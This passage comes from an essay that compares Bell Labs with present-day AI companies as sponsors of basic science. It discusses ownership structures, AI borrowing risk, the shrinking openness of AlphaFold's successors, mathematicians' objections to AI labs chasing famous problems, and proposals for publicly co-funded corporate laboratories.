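| Protection from investors | Strong, because regulators allowed AT&T a fixed return | Uneven, and dependent on each company's ownership |
| Breadth of problems | Everything a telephone network needed | Almost any field, but mainly work a computer can do |
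| Rivals | Few | Several, with similar products |
| Disclosure | Published science and cheap patent licenses | Many published results, but secret models and some secret methods |
| Duties to government | Regulated prices, and free licensing of existing patents from 1956 | No general duty to share discoveries |

The AI companies come closest to Bell Labs in breadth, and may exceed it. By Nelson's argument, this breadth should help them profit from unexpected results, because a general-purpose AI model has customers in nearly every industry. An AI company can also use some discoveries directly, such as a faster algorithm or a better material for chips.

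AI companies could also afford to fund basic research. Bell Labs' basic research in 1975 probably cost about $400 million in today's prices, and Isomorphic raised more than ten times that in one funding round. But AT&T could count on its telephone income for decades, and AI companies can't be sure of their income for that long.

Distressed Scientists compares AT&T's monopoly with AI companies' control of computing clusters and engineering talent, which it calls "a different kind of monopoly". The comparison is weak, because at least three companies have such clusters and compete fiercely for the same customers. Tsao, who wants to revive corporate research, thinks AT&T could give away its discoveries because it was a monopoly, and that even dominant companies now face too much pressure on profits to do so. The antitrust suit gave AT&T another reason to share, and no AI company faces a comparable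 threat over its scientific discoveries.

### Shareholders and lenders

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, which it filed on October 26, 2026, gives outside shareholders almost no control. Fortune describes the structure in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote through a single share owned by a separate company of theirs. They keep this control until fewer than three of them have remained in that company for 90 days.

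This would protect a research program from an activist investor such as Nelson Peltz, whose campaign preceded the closure of DuPont's central laboratory. It doesn't oblige the founders to start or keep such a program, and they would have good reason to close a laboratory if the company ran short of money. Shareholders who can't vote can still sell, and a company that needs new capital has to satisfy the people who provide it, which AT&T's managers rarely had to think about.

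The supply of capital may not last. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the financial system (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. It also noted that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

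If those profits disappoint, open-ended science would be among the easier things to cut, since it is a small expense that may not pay off for many years. But a famous proof is also good advertising for a model, to both customers and recruits, so an AI company may keep paying for that kind of work when it drops others. A crash could even help university scientists for a while if the owners of half-empty data centers had to rent them out cheaply.

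### What companies publish and what they keep

Google DeepMind released the code of AlphaFold2 in 2021 and let anyone, including drug companies, use the predictions. AlphaFold 3, which it developed with Isomorphic, also predicts how a protein fits together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which is much closer to what a drug designer needs. When *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, the two companies withheld the code and offered a website for noncommercial use. Scientists protested, and in November the companies released the code, also for noncommercial use. They gave the trained model only to academics who applied for it.

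Isomorphic's current system, IsoDDE, also estimates how tightly a compound will bind to its target. The company describes it as proprietary and uses it for its own drugs and its partners'.

Each system was less open than the one before, as the predictions came closer to a product. This is to be expected under Arora and colleagues' model of corporate research, because a rival drug company could use IsoDDE to take Isomorphic's customers. In 2021 Google had hardly any drug business to protect. The restrictions may also have been necessary, since few investors would put $7.7 billion into a company that gave away its main asset.

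The harm that commercial restrictions do to science depends on how easily others can catch up. Because the AlphaFold 3 paper described the method, outside groups soon built open models of similar accuracy, including MIT's Boltz-1. An unpublished method is harder to copy. The closest precedent is Celera's control of its gene data, which held back later research even though it lasted at most two years.

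Commercial interest also delays publication in fields with no obvious product. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof model had solved three hard competition problems, but more than a year passed before a journal published the methods. The mathematician Jim Portegies told Scientific American, "We retreat behind closed doors because there is now a lot of commercial interest." In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Smithsonian Magazine reported that OpenAI published a rewritten proof and a "rewritten summary" of the model's reasoning, but not the original output.

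The rewritten proof was better for most readers. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, soon used its approach to find an improved solution, and he and colleagues used similar techniques to solve another of Erdős's problems. The original output would matter mainly to people who want to know how the model found the idea and how much human help it had. Those are the people who could check the company's account of its product.

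### The mathematicians' objection

On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, objected to AI companies using well-known problems as benchmarks. Their declaration, published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), accepts that AI can now solve major problems and could help mathematicians understand more. Their complaint is about the companies' purpose. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that someone had found a new idea, which others would then discuss, simplify and eventually teach. A company that wants to demonstrate its model has what it needs once it announces the solution, before any of this later work happens.

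The medalists also object to rushed announcements that leave no time for a proper write-up or for credit to earlier work. They worry about students as well, because supervisors often choose research problems to build a student's skills. More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Tim Gowers, also a Fields medalist, published his reasons for not signing.

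Howlett reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that the declaration appeared a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics. That month OpenAI was also defending itself in a dispute over priority. Outside researchers who used its products had been working on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, the subject of a million-dollar prize, and OpenAI's own team produced a proof too. The company said it had offered to release the results together and acknowledge the others' priority. It denied looking at specific user data. It considered it unlikely that anonymized data from those researchers' use of its products had helped improve its models, but could not rule this out. The programmer Simon Willison thinks OpenAI heard that others had solved such problems and saw a chance to show off its latest model.

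Even by OpenAI's account, the company was both a supplier to these researchers and their competitor, which makers of scientific instruments seldom are. The academic program's default of not training on researchers' data removes one worry, but it doesn't stop the company from working on the same problem with a stronger model.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that the medalists' objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before. Human mathematicians classified the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, in thousands of pages that no one person can fully understand. He writes that it may take many mathematicians to understand an AI proof, which is not necessarily a flaw.

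Nguyen is right that difficult proofs aren't new, and Sawin's work shows that people can learn from an AI's proofs. The number of new results is a harder problem. Mathematicians had decades to absorb the classification, but OpenAI released 722 papers on one day in October, less than a month after the declaration. Explaining a result takes scarce expert time, and a company that gets publicity for being first has little reason to spend much on explaining its results.

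OpenAI changed its approach on October 26, when it announced three more results, in mathematics, computer science and physics. It described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". It had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organize groups to understand the results, and these experts advised a different release strategy for each one, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

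This concedes much of the medalists' argument, since having raw data is not the same as understanding it, but it doesn't address their objection to the choice of targets. The mathematical result implied the Kakeya conjecture, one of the best-known problems in its field. The plan also relies on other people spending their time to find the explanation, whereas AT&T taught other companies how the transistor worked when it shared the device.

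### Forecasts that raise money

Some of the people who forecast a great acceleration are also raising money for it. Kevin Weil has left OpenAI since making his forecast, and by August he was seeking a valuation of at least $750 million for a new AI science company (Sunil, 2026, *Former OpenAI chief product officer seeks a valuation*). Hassabis, who predicts a "golden era for scientific discovery" within ten years, is Isomorphic's chief executive. According to The Next Web, the Leiden Declaration warns policymakers that technology companies have "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate what their products can do.

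A founder who needs a billion dollars is likely to sound optimistic whether or not the optimism is justified, so the forecast alone is weak evidence for an acceleration. But it isn't evidence against one either. Someone who sincerely expected an acceleration would also start a company and look for investors, and company leaders see new models before outsiders do.

It makes more sense to judge predictions by the reasons given for them. Amodei supports his prediction of a tenfold speed-up in biology with an argument about which experiments AI can replace or avoid, and readers can test that argument against Benjamin Jones's model whatever Anthropic stands to gain. Weil gave no unit of measurement for his "25 years in five", which is a flaw whatever his motives. MIT FutureTech describes itself as "cautiously ambivalent" about the size of the leaders' claims, but thinks the leaders have the direction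 right.

### Proposals for new corporate laboratories

Tsao's plan, published by the Federation of American Scientists in July 2025, would create about ten laboratories called "Bell Labs X". A company would host each one and supply practical problems and up-to-date technology. Each laboratory would receive about $120 million a year, with $20 million from its host and $100 million from federal agencies or philanthropies. The money would fund the laboratory as a whole instead of individual scientists' projects, and the laboratory's leaders would choose the research. After about ten years, outside funders would judge every laboratory on its contribution to public science, ignoring any benefit to the host, and renew only the best seven or eight.

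The whole plan would cost funders about $1 billion a year. Isomorphic's latest round would cover that for five years.

The design addresses the problem that Arrow and Nelson identified. In the earlier example of a $10 million basic research project, the company's expected gain was $2.9 million if the benefits took ten years to arrive, so it would refuse to fund the project. Under Tsao's split, the company would pay only about $1.7 million, so the project would be worth doing. The public would pay for the part of the benefit that goes to everyone else, without granting a monopoly.

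The same savings make the plan attractive to companies that don't need it. A host could move research it was already paying for into the new laboratory and save five sixths of the cost. It could also steer the work toward its own products, since it would supply the problems and employ the staff. Babina and colleagues found that corporate sponsors of university research tend to demand broad rights to the results. Requiring everything to be published would help, though it might deter the companies with the most interesting problems.

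The renewal contest has a different weakness. Suppose every laboratory is equally good and has a one in five chance of a major discovery in ten years. On average, eight of the ten would make no major discovery, and luck would largely determine which two or three of those eight the funders closed. Managers who foresaw this might choose safer projects that were sure to produce something by the deadline. Judging each laboratory's smaller results as well would reduce the role of luck, but it would also reward the safe projects.

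Distressed Scientists suggests that an AI company could create such a laboratory without public money. The company would reserve 15 percent of a designated computing budget for exploratory work, publish most results by default and turn some of them into new companies. The laboratory would be quicker to set up than a federal program, and its researchers would have computing power that few universities can match. The main objection, which the essay acknowledges, is that AI companies still depend on outside investors, who may consider such research wasteful. Nothing would prevent a company from abandoning the 15 percent rule in its first bad year, whereas AT&T had little to gain from cutting research.
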